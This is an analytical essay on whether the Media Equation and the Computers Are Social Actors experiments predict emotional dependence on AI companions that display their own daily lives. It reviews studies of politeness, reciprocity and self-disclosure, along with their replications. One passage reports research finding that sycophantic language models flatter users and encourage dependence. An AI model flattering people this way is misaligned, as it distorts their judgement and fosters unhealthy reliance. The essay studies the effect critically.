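# Does the Media Equation predict emotional dependence on AI companions that appear to have their own daily lives?

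## The question and the terms it depends on

Musona is an app for creating an AI companion, a chatbot for friendship, romance or company rather than for tasks. The user gives the companion an occupation and the app generates a day to match. In *An AI companion who actually lives*, Wardrake, the app's sole developer, gives the examples of a barista who makes coffee in the morning and a bartender who closes up at midnight. A user who opens the app in the evening may hear how the barista's shift went and which friend the barista ran into afterwards. The app makes up these events from the character's personality, job, neighbourhood and friends, and from the time of day. Wardrake, however, writes that companions have stories to tell "because they were actually doing things while you were gone."

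A companion's displayed daily life is the activities, relationships and plans it appears to have while the user is away. In *A Life of Its Own*, Feng, Xiao and Shen (2026) read the code of several open-source companions and describe one that saves notes about an afternoon when the user never opened the app. If the companion later mentions those notes, it seems to the user to have had "a day of its own." In *Observable Social Life Spaces*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) built an agent that plays a restaurant chef. When asked about its day, it may say, "Today I met Barr in the garden and we talked about music," referring to another simulated character. One version of the system lets users watch the chef walk about and talk to others, while another only lets them hear about it in conversation. This difference is called observability.

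Companion apps were a worry before any of this. Feng and colleagues point to an inquiry into companion chatbots that the US Federal Trade Commission opened in September 2025, and to a California law of the following month, SB 243, which sets disclosure and safety requirements for companion platforms. One of the main worries is that users will become emotionally dependent. A companion with a job and friends looks more like a person than one without them, and there is a well-known theory, the Media Equation, about how people treat machines that resemble people even slightly. So it is tempting to reason from the theory to the worry. Spelled out, the reasoning has four links:

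1. A displayed daily life acts as a social cue, meaning a feature (language, a voice, a name) that normally signals a person.
2. The cue produces social responses: the user treats or judges the companion by rules that people use with each other, such as politeness.
3. Social responses lead to repeated use and to attachment.
4. Attachment becomes emotional dependence.

Not every user who sees the display will respond socially, become attached and then become dependent. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 90% of users responded socially to the display, a third of those became attached, and a tenth of the attached became dependent. Then 3% of all users would become dependent, and some of them might have become dependent on an ordinary chatbot anyway. Dependence could therefore be rare even if there is very good evidence that people respond socially to companions.

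### What the Media Equation claims

Byron Reeves and Clifford Nass, two communication researchers at Stanford University, set out the theory in *The Media Equation* (1996). They claim that "media equal real life," meaning that people automatically treat computers, television and newer media by the same rules they use for other people and for physical places. Reeves and Nass say that this holds for everyone, including technology experts, and doesn't require sophisticated equipment. Someone can know that a computer has no feelings and still treat it with consideration. Their explanation is evolutionary. For nearly all of human history, anything that acted socially was a person, so the brain never needed a way to tell people from things that only act like them. People can override the response by thinking about it, but Reeves and Nass hold that this takes effort and tends to fail when people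 are tired or busy.

The Computers Are Social Actors (CASA) research programme tested the Media Equation on computers. In *Talking body*, Haresamudram, Torre and colleagues (2024) describe CASA as narrower than the Media Equation because it concerns only technologies that people perceive as giving social cues and having some agency. A displayed daily life is a social cue, and a character that goes places without being asked may also seem to have agency.

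Feng and colleagues write that an apparent life of one's own is a cue known to invite "attributions of mind." Attributing a mind to a machine is anthropomorphism, and Reeves and Nass deny that their theory is based on anthropomorphism. Their theory concerns mindless responses, which people show without believing on reflection that anyone is there. A user who comes to think that the barista has wishes and moods is doing something else, or at least something more. Evidence that companions seem to have minds when they display daily lives would matter for the question of dependence, but it wouldn't by itself be evidence for the Media Equation.

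Reeves and Nass also explain how to derive predictions from the theory. They take a social science finding about how people respond to each other and replace the word for the person with a computer or some other medium. "People like other people who flatter them" becomes "people will like computers that flatter them." They then test this prediction with an experiment, which they consider important because they did not assume that the result would be the same for media.

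To apply this recipe to the barista, we need to start with a finding about people. For example, people may warm to acquaintances who tell them about their day. Substitution then gives the plausible prediction that users will warm to companions that do the same. But this prediction only covers warmth, because the original finding was about warmth. To predict dependence, we would need a finding that hearing about another person's day makes the listener emotionally dependent on that person, and it is far from obvious that this is true. Plenty of people hear about a colleague's weekend every Monday for years without becoming dependent on that colleague.

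### Liking, engagement, attachment and dependence

People who say that someone is "hooked" on a companion may mean any of several things, and the four-link inference needs them kept apart.

Liking is the pleasure someone takes in the companion, and engagement is how often and how long they use it. A user might find the barista's stories charming and recommend the app to a friend, yet open it only once a month. That user likes the companion but shows hardly any engagement.

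Engagement can be high without attachment. Musona offers breathing exercises alongside the conversation, and someone might do one with the barista every night, then move to a rival app because it costs less and never think of the barista again. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots in practice, makes a similar distinction in its rules for classifying conversations. Gratitude, good rapport and reliance on a chatbot for tasks don't count as attachment. Neither does telling the chatbot about a trauma or a failing marriage, unless the user also speaks of a relationship with it or depends emotionally on its replies. These rules help to separate attachment from heavy use, but they do little to separate it from dependence because they put attachment and "co-dependency" under one heading.

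The term "attachment" comes from developmental psychology. *Object Relations, Dependency, and Attachment* (Ainsworth, 1969), which is about infants and their mothers, defines it as an affectional tie to one specific individual. The tie lasts, even through absence, and people can form one at any age without being helpless or immature. Ainsworth excluded anything transient, so a social response such as being polite to a computer during a laboratory session is not attachment. Attachment to an AI companion here means a bond in which the user seeks closeness to that particular companion for comfort and security and is distressed by separation from it.

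A person can have such a bond without being dependent. For example, a user who has talked to the same companion for three years may miss it during an outage and grieve if the company shuts it down, but still take bad news to a sister first and be able to leave the app alone during a busy week. Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026) hold in *From Reliance to Overreliance* that attachment, intimacy or affection towards an AI can be meaningful without undermining a person's well-being or autonomy.

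Emotional dependence is reliance on the companion for emotional regulation (calming down, cheering up, getting through a bad evening) that the user finds hard to give up and that persists despite harm or distress. The nearest term in Nguyen and colleagues is emotional overreliance, which is reliance that becomes increasingly intense, compulsive, exclusive or autonomy-reducing. They look at the form the reliance takes, such as whether the user has trouble disengaging or hands important judgements over to the AI. They don't set a threshold by intensity alone, because someone would then have to decide how much comfort from a machine is too much. They also treat harm as a possible result of overreliance, not as part of its definition. Emotional dependence is a little stricter because it requires the reliance to persist despite harm or distress.

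People can skip some of these four stages, although the inference more or less treats them as a sequence. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) borrow from psychology a distinction between liking an experience and wanting it, where wanting is the drive to seek it out or continue it. The two usually occur together, but sometimes people keep wanting what they enjoy less and less, which Kirk and colleagues describe as one way dependence can emerge. For example, a user might keep opening the app every night despite no longer enjoying it much.

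Dependence can also occur without attachment. In the older literature that Ainsworth reviewed, dependency meant seeking help, attention or approval, largely regardless of who gave it. A user who needs reassurance from a chatbot to get through an evening, but doesn't care which chatbot, fits that description.

A job, a circle of friends and a story about yesterday's shift make one companion distinguishable from the next. They also give it social continuity, the appearance of being the same individual from day to day with a life that goes on in between. If displaying a daily life has an effect, it therefore seems more likely to be on attachment to a particular companion than on a general need for soothing. Even an effect on attachment is uncertain. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) explains the strong pull of companions by their reciprocity, perceived empathy,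 validation, lack of judgement and persistent availability. That list doesn't include having a life of one's own, and a companion who is working a barista shift is, at least within the story, less available than a chatbot without a job.

### Three meanings of "predict"

The answer depends on what "predict" means. It can refer to what the Media Equation entails about dependence, to a forecast about individual users, or to the effect of making a companion appear to have its own daily life.

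If "predict" means "entail", the question is whether someone who accepts the Media Equation must, to be consistent, also expect companions that appear to have daily lives to make their users dependent. We can answer this by reading the theory carefully, without observing any users. The theory covers the step from social cue to social response, but the steps to attachment and dependence need further premises from elsewhere.

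Even the early part of the chain is uncertain. Reeves and Nass think that people need very little encouragement to respond socially: "When in doubt, treat it as human." A companion that chats fluently under its own name presumably prompts a social response before it ever mentions a job. Displaying a daily life could then add to that response only if the response comes in degrees. Reeves and Nass do say that media are more enjoyable to use the more closely they conform to social and physical rules, but this supports a prediction about liking a companion, not about depending on it.

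Forecasting dependence means identifying which users are more likely to develop it. Here the forecast would be that users who respond more strongly to the companion in the first week (who are more polite to it, say, or more careful of its supposed feelings) are more likely to be dependent some months later. Testing this means measuring the response early, following the same people, and measuring dependence afterwards. The Media Equation is an odd basis for such a forecast, since its boldest claim is that everybody responds, and a trait that everyone shares to the same degree can't distinguish the few who will become dependent. The forecast requires people to differ in how strongly they respond, and the theory does little to explain why they would.

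The causal claim is that giving a companion an apparent daily life, with nothing else changed, makes more of its users dependent. Testing this requires a comparison with an otherwise identical companion. Comparing Musona users with people who have no companion wouldn't be enough, because Wardrake also advertises long-term memory, selfies, a voice and messages that the companion sends first. If Musona's users were unusually dependent, any of these features could be responsible, or the app might attract people who were already prone to dependence. Randomly assigning people to versions with and without the apparent daily life would deal with both problems.

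The statistician Shmueli (2011), in *To Explain or to Predict?*, warns that many disciplines assume a model that explains causes well will also predict well. A user's warm response to a companion's daily life could predict dependence even if the daily life doesn't cause it. In an invented example, 100 users are randomly assigned to a barista with a daily life and 100 to the same barista without one. In each group, 40 users are lonely and respond warmly to the barista. Half of these lonely users become dependent, and nobody else does. A warm response therefore predicts dependence well, but the daily life did not cause the dependence, because 20 users became dependent in each group.

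In a different outcome, thirty users become dependent with the display and ten without it, in the same proportions among warm and cool responders. The display has tripled dependence, but how warmly a user responds does not predict their risk.

This second outcome would also be a problem for the Media Equation, even though dependence rose as the four-link inference predicted. The display did not change users' social responses, so it must have increased dependence in some other way. Perhaps people kept coming back to find out what happened next, as they do with a television serial. A rise in dependence would support the inference only if the display strengthened social responses and that change increased dependence.

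## The original Media Equation experiments

The best-known evidence that people apply social rules to machines comes from laboratory experiments that Clifford Nass and co-authors ran at Stanford, mostly in the 1990s. These experiments test the second link of the inference, from social cue to social response. Whether they support anything beyond that link depends on what the researchers had people do, for how long, and what they measured.

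### Politeness to a computer

Nass, Steuer and Tauber reported the politeness experiment in 1994, and Nass, Moon and Carney published a fuller account in 1999. It starts from an ordinary rule of manners: people give a kinder answer to someone who asks "How did I do?" than to a third party who asks how that person did. Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, a replication that did not find the effect, sets out the procedure from the original script:

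1. A desktop computer displayed 20 facts about American culture, such as the share of teenagers who kiss on the first date. After each one, the participant indicated how much he or she already knew about it. The experimenter said that the computer would choose facts to suit the participant from a stock of 1,000, so that people would feel they were interacting with it and not just reading. In reality everyone got the same facts in the same order.
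2. The computer gave a multiple-choice test of 12 questions. Participants believed that every question had a correct answer, which wasn't true.
3. The computer went through the test question by question. It told every participant that 8 of the 12 answers were right, and it praised its own teaching with lines such as "this computer performed extremely well."
4. The participant rated the session on a list of adjectives, including "helpful", "friendly" and "competent". One group did this on the computer that had taught them and another on an identical computer elsewhere. A third group used pencil and paper.

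Each group had ten people, all Stanford undergraduates. Ratings on the researchers' positivity index averaged 5.6 when the computer asked about itself and 4.5 when the other computer asked. This is a large effect, since which computer asked the questions accounted for about a third of the variation in ratings (omega-squared was 0.36). People who answered on the computer they were rating also gave more similar answers, with an average spread of 2.0, compared with 2.5 for those who answered on the other computer. That fits politeness, because white lies vary less than honest opinions do. But with only ten people in a group, a couple of unusually generous raters can move the average a lot, so the true effect could have been much smaller.

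The computer called itself "this computer", never "I". It addressed the participant as "you" without a name and displayed nothing that suggested a self or emotions. It showed no pictures of characters and played no sounds. The researchers did this to reduce social demand characteristics, which are features of the situation that hint a social answer is wanted. If the machine had chatted like a person, a sceptic could say that participants were just playing along.

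This makes the result more striking but harder to apply to companions. Musona's barista has a name, says "I" and has friends. The politeness experiment shows how few cues are enough for a social response, but we can learn little from it about what happens when a designer adds more. Reeves and Nass did try one richer cue, repeating the experiment with recorded human speech in place of text. They found the same pattern, but the voices "did not make the interaction any more social than text." If a voice adds nothing to politeness, a job at a coffee shop might not either. The studies were small, though, and could easily have missed a modest difference. Politeness may also be a poor measure for detecting one, since people can show only so much of it in a questionnaire.

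### Teammates, flattery, favours and personality

Besides politeness, which people show to strangers, Nass and his co-authors tested social rules that have more to do with getting along with someone.

In *Can computers be teammates?* (Nass, Fogg and Moon, 1996), 56 students worked on the Desert Survival Problem, which involves ranking items such as a flashlight and a compass by how useful they would be to someone stranded in the desert. Each student ranked the items, exchanged information about each one with a computer, and then ranked them again. The researchers told half the students that they were on the "blue team" with the "blue computer", and the other half that they were a "blue individual" working with a "green computer". Separately, they told half the students that they would get the same evaluation as the computer, and the other half that they would be evaluated only on their own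 work. The computer presented identical information to everyone. The program calculated the computer's ranking from the student's, so that the two rankings differed by the same amount for every student.

Sharing an evaluation with the computer affected every outcome. Students who did so felt more like part of a team, saw themselves as more similar to the computer and more cooperative, and thought its information was better and friendlier. They also moved their final rankings further towards the computer's. The team label had no measurable effect, though later summaries sometimes wrongly credit it, as Haresamudram and colleagues do. The difference matters for companions because an app can easily call a character the user's friend or partner, but people in this experiment responded to having something at stake together, and a story about the barista's shift doesn't give the user anything to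 win or lose.

In the flattery experiment in *Silicon sycophants* (Fogg and Nass, 1997), 41 people played a guessing game with a computer and suggested questions that might help it in future games. Grekin, Beatty and Ondersma (2019), in *Mobile Health Interventions*, describe three groups. Some participants believed that the computer's praise reflected the quality of their suggestions, others knew that the praise was preprogrammed and unrelated to their suggestions, and a third group got only a neutral message to begin the next round. People who knew the praise was preprogrammed were in a better mood than the neutral group, thought they had performed better, and rated the computer and the interaction more highly. Their responses were similar to those of people who thought the praise was sincere.

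In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied language models that flatter users by agreeing with them too readily. According to a summary by Stanford University (2026), people who got interpersonal advice from such models became more convinced that they were right and less empathetic, yet still preferred the agreeable models. The title refers to "dependence", but people can prefer an agreeable adviser and still be able to give it up.

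Fogg and Nass (1997), in *How Users Reciprocate to Computers*, tested whether people return favours to computers. A computer ran what looked like a web search for each of 76 participants, giving half of them very useful results and the other half mediocre ones. Participants could then help a computer build a colour palette by comparing colours for as long as they liked. Some did this on the computer that had run the search and others on an identical one. Among people who had received useful results, those who used the same computer did an average of 11.0 comparisons, while those who used the other one did 5.9. Those on the same computer also spent longer on the task (104 seconds compared with 60) and made fewer mistakes.

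People who had received mediocre results from a computer and then worked with the same computer did worse work for it than people who had switched computers, and they were in a worse mood. Fogg and Nass call this retaliation. So social rules can also push users away from a machine. By the same logic, a user might react more badly to a companion that forgets their birthday if it had seemed like a friend.

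The last of these experiments concerned personality. In *Can Computer Personalities Be Human Personalities?*, Nass, Moon and colleagues (1995) used a test to sort 48 people into dominant and submissive types, then paired each at random with a dominant or submissive computer. Both computers gave the same information, but the dominant one displayed assertions and commands, expressed high confidence and always went first, while the submissive one displayed questions and suggestions, expressed low confidence and went second. People paired with a computer like themselves rated it friendlier and more competent, enjoyed the interaction more, and were more satisfied with their own performance.

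In the politeness and reciprocity experiments, people treated a particular machine differently from an identical one because of their earlier interaction with it. This matters for attachment because a user who regarded all chatbots as interchangeable could hardly become attached to one. The experiments suggest that people can treat a machine as a particular individual very quickly, but they don't show that the distinction lasts until the next day.

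### The mindlessness explanation

In *Machines and Mindlessness*, Nass and Moon (2000) use the psychologist Ellen Langer's idea of mindlessness to explain why people return favours to desktop computers. People act mindlessly when a few cues lead them to follow a familiar script and ignore other things they know. A computer uses words, takes turns and does a job that a person might do. These cues lead people to follow their script for dealing with other people, without considering that the computer has no feelings to hurt.

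Nass and Moon sort the evidence by the kind of habit involved. People overuse social categories, for example by applying gender stereotypes to computers. They also show overlearned behaviour, such as politeness and reciprocity, which they have practised so often that it is automatic. And they commit to labels too early, for example by rating the content on a "specialist" television set as better than the content on a "generalist" one.

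Nass and his colleagues came to reject anthropomorphism as an explanation, although it might seem simpler and Nass had once used the word himself. In *Computers Are Social Actors*, the summary of a 1992 seminar talk, he wrote that the experiments showed "computer-sophisticated individuals exhibit anthropomorphism" (Nass, 1992).

After the politeness experiment, Reeves and Nass told the participants what the researchers had predicted, and every one of them denied having changed an evaluation to be polite to a computer. They were also unlikely to believe that computers have feelings, since all of them used computers every day and many wrote programs. Nass, Fogg and Moon add that the responses in their teammate experiment differed from ordinary anthropomorphism. People who yell at a car tend to do so briefly and know that they are doing it, and anthropomorphism varies from person to person,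 since only a few people name their cars. The responses in the teammate experiment lasted the whole session, the students were unaware of them, and the researchers had predicted them from theory.

Another possibility is that participants were being polite to the programmer, who is a real person. Reeves and Nass asked about this, and nobody reported thinking of the programmer. They also point out that participants who used two computers assumed the same person had programmed both. Politeness to the programmer should then have raised the ratings on both machines equally.

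The argument against anthropomorphism is weaker than the argument against the programmer, because it works only if anthropomorphism has to be a conscious belief. *Anthropomorphism of computers* questions that assumption by asking whether the tendency could be mindless. Someone might treat a computer as having feelings without consciously believing that it does. Participants' denials can't settle the matter, because people can't report a belief they aren't aware of, and some may have been embarrassed to admit being polite to a computer.

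For emotional dependence, the kind of behaviour the explanation covers matters more than who is right about the word. Mindless politeness takes little effort, and people extend it to almost anybody. Someone can thank a bus driver every morning without caring which driver turns up. A user who lies awake because the companion app is down misses a particular companion, and generally knows it. The original researchers took their participants' unawareness as evidence that the responses were mindless, whereas longing is something a person feels. Mindless responses might still grow into a felt bond over many conversations, but that claim needs separate evidence.

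Nass, Fogg and Moon nearly make this distinction themselves. They mention anecdotes of people who become emotionally attached to their typewriters, which is the closest their paper comes to discussing attachment. But they use affection for an old typewriter as an example of conscious anthropomorphism, which they contrast with the responses in their experiment.

### What the researchers measured

| Experiment | People | Outcomes | Length |
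|---|---|---|---|
| Politeness | 30 | Ratings of the computer and the session; how much the ratings varied | One session of tutoring, testing and scoring |
| Teammates | 56 | Team feeling, similarity, cooperation, openness to influence, quality and friendliness of information; change in rankings | About 50 minutes |
| Flattery | 41 | Mood, view of one's own performance, ratings of the computer and the interaction | One guessing game |
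| Reciprocity | 76 | Amount of help, time spent helping, accuracy, mood | Two tasks; the second took one to two minutes on average after a useful search |
| Personality | 48 | Perceived dominance, friendliness and competence of the computer; satisfaction | One problem-solving task |

Most of these outcomes are kinds of liking. In a footnote, Nass, Fogg and Moon concede that all their questionnaire indices could arguably reflect just positive or negative feeling, though they think the statistics support treating them separately. None of the five experiments measured whether people missed the computer afterwards, whether losing access to it distressed them, or whether they had trouble stopping. One of the eight items in the teammate questionnaire's index of openness to influence does use the word "dependence", but it refers to dependence on the computer's suggestions about desert survival.

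In the reciprocity experiment, participants could stop comparing colours whenever they chose. The extra 44 seconds they spent on the task are the best evidence of engagement, although they still stopped after less than two minutes.

*The Media Equation* contains some hints of distress at losing a character, but only in anecdotes and advice to designers. Reeves and Nass describe a software project in which a bug made an on-screen character vanish, which disturbed users because they felt that the character had left in anger. They also say that people find it hard to replace a familiar character because they don't want to hurt its feelings, and they recommend that characters say goodbye before leaving the screen. Good manners explain both cases as well as separation distress does, since a guest who walks out in the middle of dinner upsets even a host who has only just met them.

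A later experiment by Zadro and co-authors, described by Grekin and colleagues, did measure distress. Participants played catch on a screen with two other characters. Those who stopped receiving the ball after the first throw or two felt angrier than those who kept getting it, and had a lower sense of belonging and lower self-esteem. This happened even when they knew that a computer controlled the other players. So machines can hurt people's feelings, but the participants had only just met these characters, and being left out by strangers hurts even without any attachment to them.

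The short sessions are also a problem. Scholten, Kelders and Van Gemert-Pijnen (2017), in *Self-Guided Web-Based Interventions*, observe that most studies of virtual coaches last only tens of minutes, which makes it hard to study how a relationship with one develops. They cite two exceptions that ran for more than 28 days. In both, people preferred a coach that expressed emotion, but it didn't change their exercise or eating habits any more than the alternative did. Users can evidently prefer a character for a month without it having much influence on their behavior.

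Early results can also be a poor guide to later ones. Grekin and colleagues describe a weight-loss trial in which some people received automated feedback from a computer and others received emails from a human counsellor. After three months both groups had lost similar amounts of weight, but after six months the counsellor's group had lost more. The trial wasn't about attachment, but if it had ended at three months, the computer's feedback would have seemed as effective as the counsellor's.

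The five experiments also did not compare a computer with a human being. Each compared one computer condition with another, and the researchers then noted that the result matched what psychologists had found among people. This can show that people's responses to computers go in the same direction as their responses to other people, but not that they are equally strong. The publisher of *The Media Equation*, CSLI Publications, nevertheless advertises the book as showing that interactions with media are "identical to real social relationships."

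Studies that directly compared people's responses to computers and to humans found differences. In Shechtman and Horowitz's *Media Inequality in Conversation*, all participants had a text conversation with the same scripted program, but those who believed their partner was human did far more to establish a relationship. Aharoni and Fridlund (2006) likewise found that people tried harder to engage or appease an interviewer they thought was human. Grekin and colleagues conclude that social reactions to computers are consistently detectable but smaller than reactions to people, and that it is unclear whether these reactions lead to long-term relationships. They also describe a trial in which patients with cocaine dependence rated their working relationship with a computerised therapy program and with their counsellors. The program scored about as well as the counsellors on agreeing goals and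 tasks, but lower on emotional bond, though still above the neutral midpoint.

### Moon's study of self-disclosure

Of all this work, Youngme Moon's study *Intimate Exchanges* (2000) most closely resembles what companions do. Among people, confiding helps acquaintances become friends, and when one person confides, the other tends to do the same. Moon tested whether a computer could start this kind of exchange. The study appeared in a consumer research journal, and Moon was interested in how companies might get customers to reveal more about themselves.

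Participants were interviewed on a computer, with questions such as what they disliked about their appearance and what they felt most guilty about. One group saw only the questions, while the other first saw something the computer disclosed about itself. Grekin and colleagues report that before the question about guilt, the second group read that "this computer crashes for reasons that are not apparent to its user", usually at the worst possible moment. People who received these disclosures revealed more, gave longer answers, and reported being more attracted to the computer, which in this kind of research means roughly that they liked it more.

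In her first experiment, Moon found that both reciprocity and the sequence of the exchange mattered. Her second provided evidence that intimate exchanges can affect how consumers behave in later interactions.

An AI companion that plays a barista might tell the user about a humiliating mistake at work and then ask how the user's day went. This follows Moon's procedure almost exactly, so her result gives reason to expect that the user will answer more openly and like the companion more. If the exchange happens every night, the user will also have told the companion many private things and may not want to start again with another. This could plausibly turn a social response into attachment.

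Moon didn't test that route, however. Her participants answered an interviewer's questions. They didn't go to the computer for comfort, and their greater candour doesn't show that they would have wanted to. People tell doctors things they hide from their families, but few become emotionally dependent on their doctors.

Moon's study also separates self-disclosure from a human-like daily life, which companions combine. The computer disclosed facts about being a computer, and had no job, friends or recent outings to describe. Whether a fictional human life works better is a question for later trials of agents with backstories. If disclosure is what makes people open up, a displayed daily life may not be necessary, and a chatbot that admitted to losing track of long conversations might do just as well for an evening. But it would soon run out of things to disclose, while a companion presented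 as a barista would have something new to tell after every shift.

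## Whether the effects have held up as computers became familiar

A computer that taught facts and then praised its own teaching was new to the students in the Stanford experiments. People who download a companion app today have used talking machines for years, and after three months of nightly chats they are also used to that particular companion. These two kinds of familiarity would break the four-link inference in different ways. If people who grew up with computers no longer respond to them socially, the second link fails for nearly everyone. If the response fades only as each user gets used to a companion, new users will still show it, but it may be gone before an attachment forms.

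Reeves and Nass expected neither, since on their evolutionary explanation a few decades of computers can't have changed how the brain works.

### Repeating the politeness experiment

Heyselaar tested this in 2022 by repeating the politeness experiment, following the original script, with 132 people at Radboud University in the Netherlands. Afterwards, 74 people rated the session on the computer that had taught them, and 58 rated it on an identical one next door.

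Both groups gave an average rating of 5.7. Cohen's d is the gap between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual scores, and by convention 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. It was more than 1 in the original study and −0.03 in Heyselaar's. She also found no sign of white lies, since answers varied about as much on the same computer (an average spread of 2.2) as on the other one (2.1). Her sample gave her an 80% chance of detecting a medium effect. People may still be slightly polite to desktop computers, but her study would almost certainly have detected an effect of the original size.

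Heyselaar's explanation is novelty. The Stanford students used computers every day, but mostly for email and word processing, so a computer that behaved at all socially surprised them. She thinks people respond socially to a technology while it is emerging and stop once it is ordinary, which she warns could happen with chatbots and robots within a generation. She lists later studies that found social responses to things that were new at the time, such as a talking navigation system in 2005 and a lost robot asking for help in 2016. She also lists studies that found none, of a text chatbot in 2003 and robots in 2021, and says the technology was no longer new. Those two examples don't quite fit her explanation, because few people were chatting with bots in 2003 and few had a robot at home in 2021. Unless researchers measure how new a technology is to the people using it, they could end up calling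 it novel just because it produced the effect.

Heyselaar also concedes other explanations. Her computers were not the original model, and people now tend to assume that machines share data through the cloud. Participants who thought the second computer would pass their ratings to the first had a reason to be polite on both. The scores fit this explanation quite well, since her participants' 5.7 is close to the 5.6 that the Stanford students gave on the computer they were rating and well above the 4.5 they gave on the other one. But those ratings come from different countries and decades, and the Dutch participants may simply have enjoyed the session more. Heyselaar left out the pencil-and-paper group, which would have helped because people don't expect a computer to receive ratings they write on paper.

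The cloud explanation points to a difference between old computers and companions. Musona's barista is the same character on a phone and on a laptop. If users are polite to anything, it is presumably the character, and an experiment that swaps one machine for another can't detect politeness toward a character.

The effect may also have been smaller from the start than it looked in those small original groups, in which case nothing faded. An experiment with robots makes this more plausible. FORRT's *Are People Polite to Computers?*, an entry in a database of replications, lists one attempt by Leichtmann and Nitsch (2020) to repeat the 1999 version of the politeness study, and marks it as failed. They had 107 students at a military university talk for about a minute and a half with Pepper, a humanoid robot. Pepper's script included questions about favourite colours and a plan to paint the laboratory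 walls glitter-pink. Then Pepper, a different robot or a tablet asked the students to rate Pepper.

On a five-point likeability scale, Pepper scored 3.05 when it asked for the rating itself, 2.78 when the other robot asked and 3.09 when the tablet asked. The difference between the two robot conditions is consistent with politeness (d = 0.41), but it is too uncertain to rule out zero, and the ratings were highest when the tablet asked, although it had the fewest social cues. A loss of novelty doesn't explain this result well, because only five of the students had been in a robot experiment before. If new technology brings out politeness, Pepper should have done so.

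The effects have held up somewhat better with chatbots. *Evolving chatbots, shifted perceptions* (2026), from Tilburg University, repeats Liebrecht and Van der Weegen's 2019 experiment on brands' chatbots. Giving the chatbot a more human writing style, called a "conversational human voice", still increased social presence, the sense of being with someone, which in turn improved people's attitude to the brand. But the effects were generally smaller than in 2019, and the style had no significant overall effect on how warm the chatbot seemed. Replications often find smaller effects even when nothing in the world has changed, so this decline is only weak evidence that people are getting used to chatbots.

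### Two revisions of the theory

Nass and Moon argued that people mindlessly apply to computers the scripts they use with other people. In *Building a Stronger CASA*, Gambino, Fox and Ratan (2020) propose that after years of experience people also have scripts for dealing with machines, and apply those just as mindlessly. On this view, someone who gives a computer a blunt rating may be doing so out of habit, without considering that it has no feelings.

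Some studies found that people's responses changed with repeated contact. In one, children's social responses to robots declined over time. In another, people did not trust a smartphone assistant at first but came to trust it over two months.

This predicts that someone who uses a companion every day for months will start with human manners and then drop the ones that turn out not to matter. In the first week the user may ask how the companion's barista shift went and apologise for a late reply. If nothing happens when the user forgets to ask, the question will probably disappear. But a script for companions can also include things that few people would do to a friend, such as waking them at three in the morning or going over the same worry forty nights in a row. Users could then become less polite as they rely on the companion more. If so, the measures that Nass and his colleagues used would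 be a bad early warning of dependence, because they track social responses such as politeness.

The weakness of this revision is that it doesn't specify in advance what the scripts contain, so it fits the children who lost interest and the adults who gained trust equally well. Gambino and colleagues accept that the first step is to find out which scripts people have.

Lombard and Xu (2021), in *Social Responses to Media Technologies in the 21st Century*, revise the theory by ranking social cues as primary or secondary. The primary cues are a face, eye gaze, gestures, a human-sounding voice and a human or animal shape, and any one of them is enough to make a machine seem like a social actor. Secondary cues, which include size, motion and language, are not enough by themselves. Language is secondary because its effect depends so much on the wording. For example, a water bottle labelled "drink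 me" may seem more social than one labelled "drink it". They also hold that the quality of cues matters more than their number.

They also combine the two rival explanations, mindlessness and anthropomorphism. People see a machine with many strong cues as human-like without meaning to, but a strong response to a machine with few cues takes some deliberate imagination, as when a driver names a beloved car.

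A companion's daily life described in text is a language cue, so it is weak on this ranking. Giving the barista a lifelike voice should increase automatic social responses more than giving the barista a job. Watching the simulated restaurant chef walk about should also have more effect than reading about the chef's day, because it adds a body and gestures. The text version would work mainly on users who are willing to imagine the rest, and people differ in this. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), for example, people with a stronger desire to connect socially also anthropomorphised the chatbot more.

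The effects of primary cues should last for months, since Lombard and Xu trace them to evolved biases, but the effects of secondary cues may not. They cite a study in which people let a short robot come closer than a tall one in a single trial, but this difference disappeared over three weeks of repeated trials. They also describe social signals, which are impressions such as personality or uniqueness that people form from several cues, sometimes over a long period. If a companion's apparent daily life works this way, it would have little effect in the first week and more by the third month, once the barista seems like a distinct individual to the user.

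An experiment could distinguish between the two revisions by comparing text companions with and without a daily life after one week and again after three months. Users would pay less attention to the barista's news over time if they were following a script learned from experience, because they would discover that they could ignore it, but they would pay more attention if their impression of the companion was forming slowly.

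Some evidence goes against the ranking. Reeves and Nass found that recorded human speech, a primary cue, produced no more politeness than text. More recent work suggests that human-like cues do matter, but for a reason that fits poorly with the four-link inference. *The Tool-to-Entity Threshold* (2026) summarises a 2021 meta-analysis (a study that pools the results of many others) by Blut and co-authors, covering 108 samples and 11,053 people. Human-like features moderately increased people's intention to use a robot, more by making it seem intelligent, useful and easy to use than by creating rapport. Cues can therefore increase use without much of a relationship, although rapport probably matters more in a companion than in a service robot.

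### Social rules and language models

Language models can hold a far better conversation than any machine Nass had, so they are a good test of what language can do without a face or a voice. *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* (Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 492 people. Participants completed a text version of the Fast Friends Procedure, a method for building a relationship quickly, and received replies that either people or a language model had written beforehand. In emotional conversations, participants felt closer to the model than to the human partners, but only when the researchers labelled the model as human. Kleinert and colleagues attribute this advantage to greater self-disclosure in the model's replies.

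This extends Moon's result on self-disclosure from liking to closeness, and suggests that Lombard and Xu rank language too low. A companion that describes its day in text may not need a face to have an effect. But the Media Equation doesn't explain why a label should matter so much when the words were the same.

Other recent experiments show that people apply some social rules to machines but not others. *Exploring the Effects of Chatbot Anthropomorphism and Human Empathy* (2025) compares the help people gave to a partner identified as a chatbot or as a human. When the partner expressed more emotion, practical help, averaged across the study's groups, rose from about 3.8 to 4.4 for the human (a d of roughly 0.6) but only from about 3.8 to 3.9 for the chatbot (roughly 0.1). Emotional support rose for both, from 0.39 to 0.54 for the human and from 0.32 to 0.44 for the chatbot. So people gave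 more comfort to a chatbot that expressed more emotion, but little additional practical help, and comfort is mostly what an AI companion invites when it says it had a bad shift as a barista.

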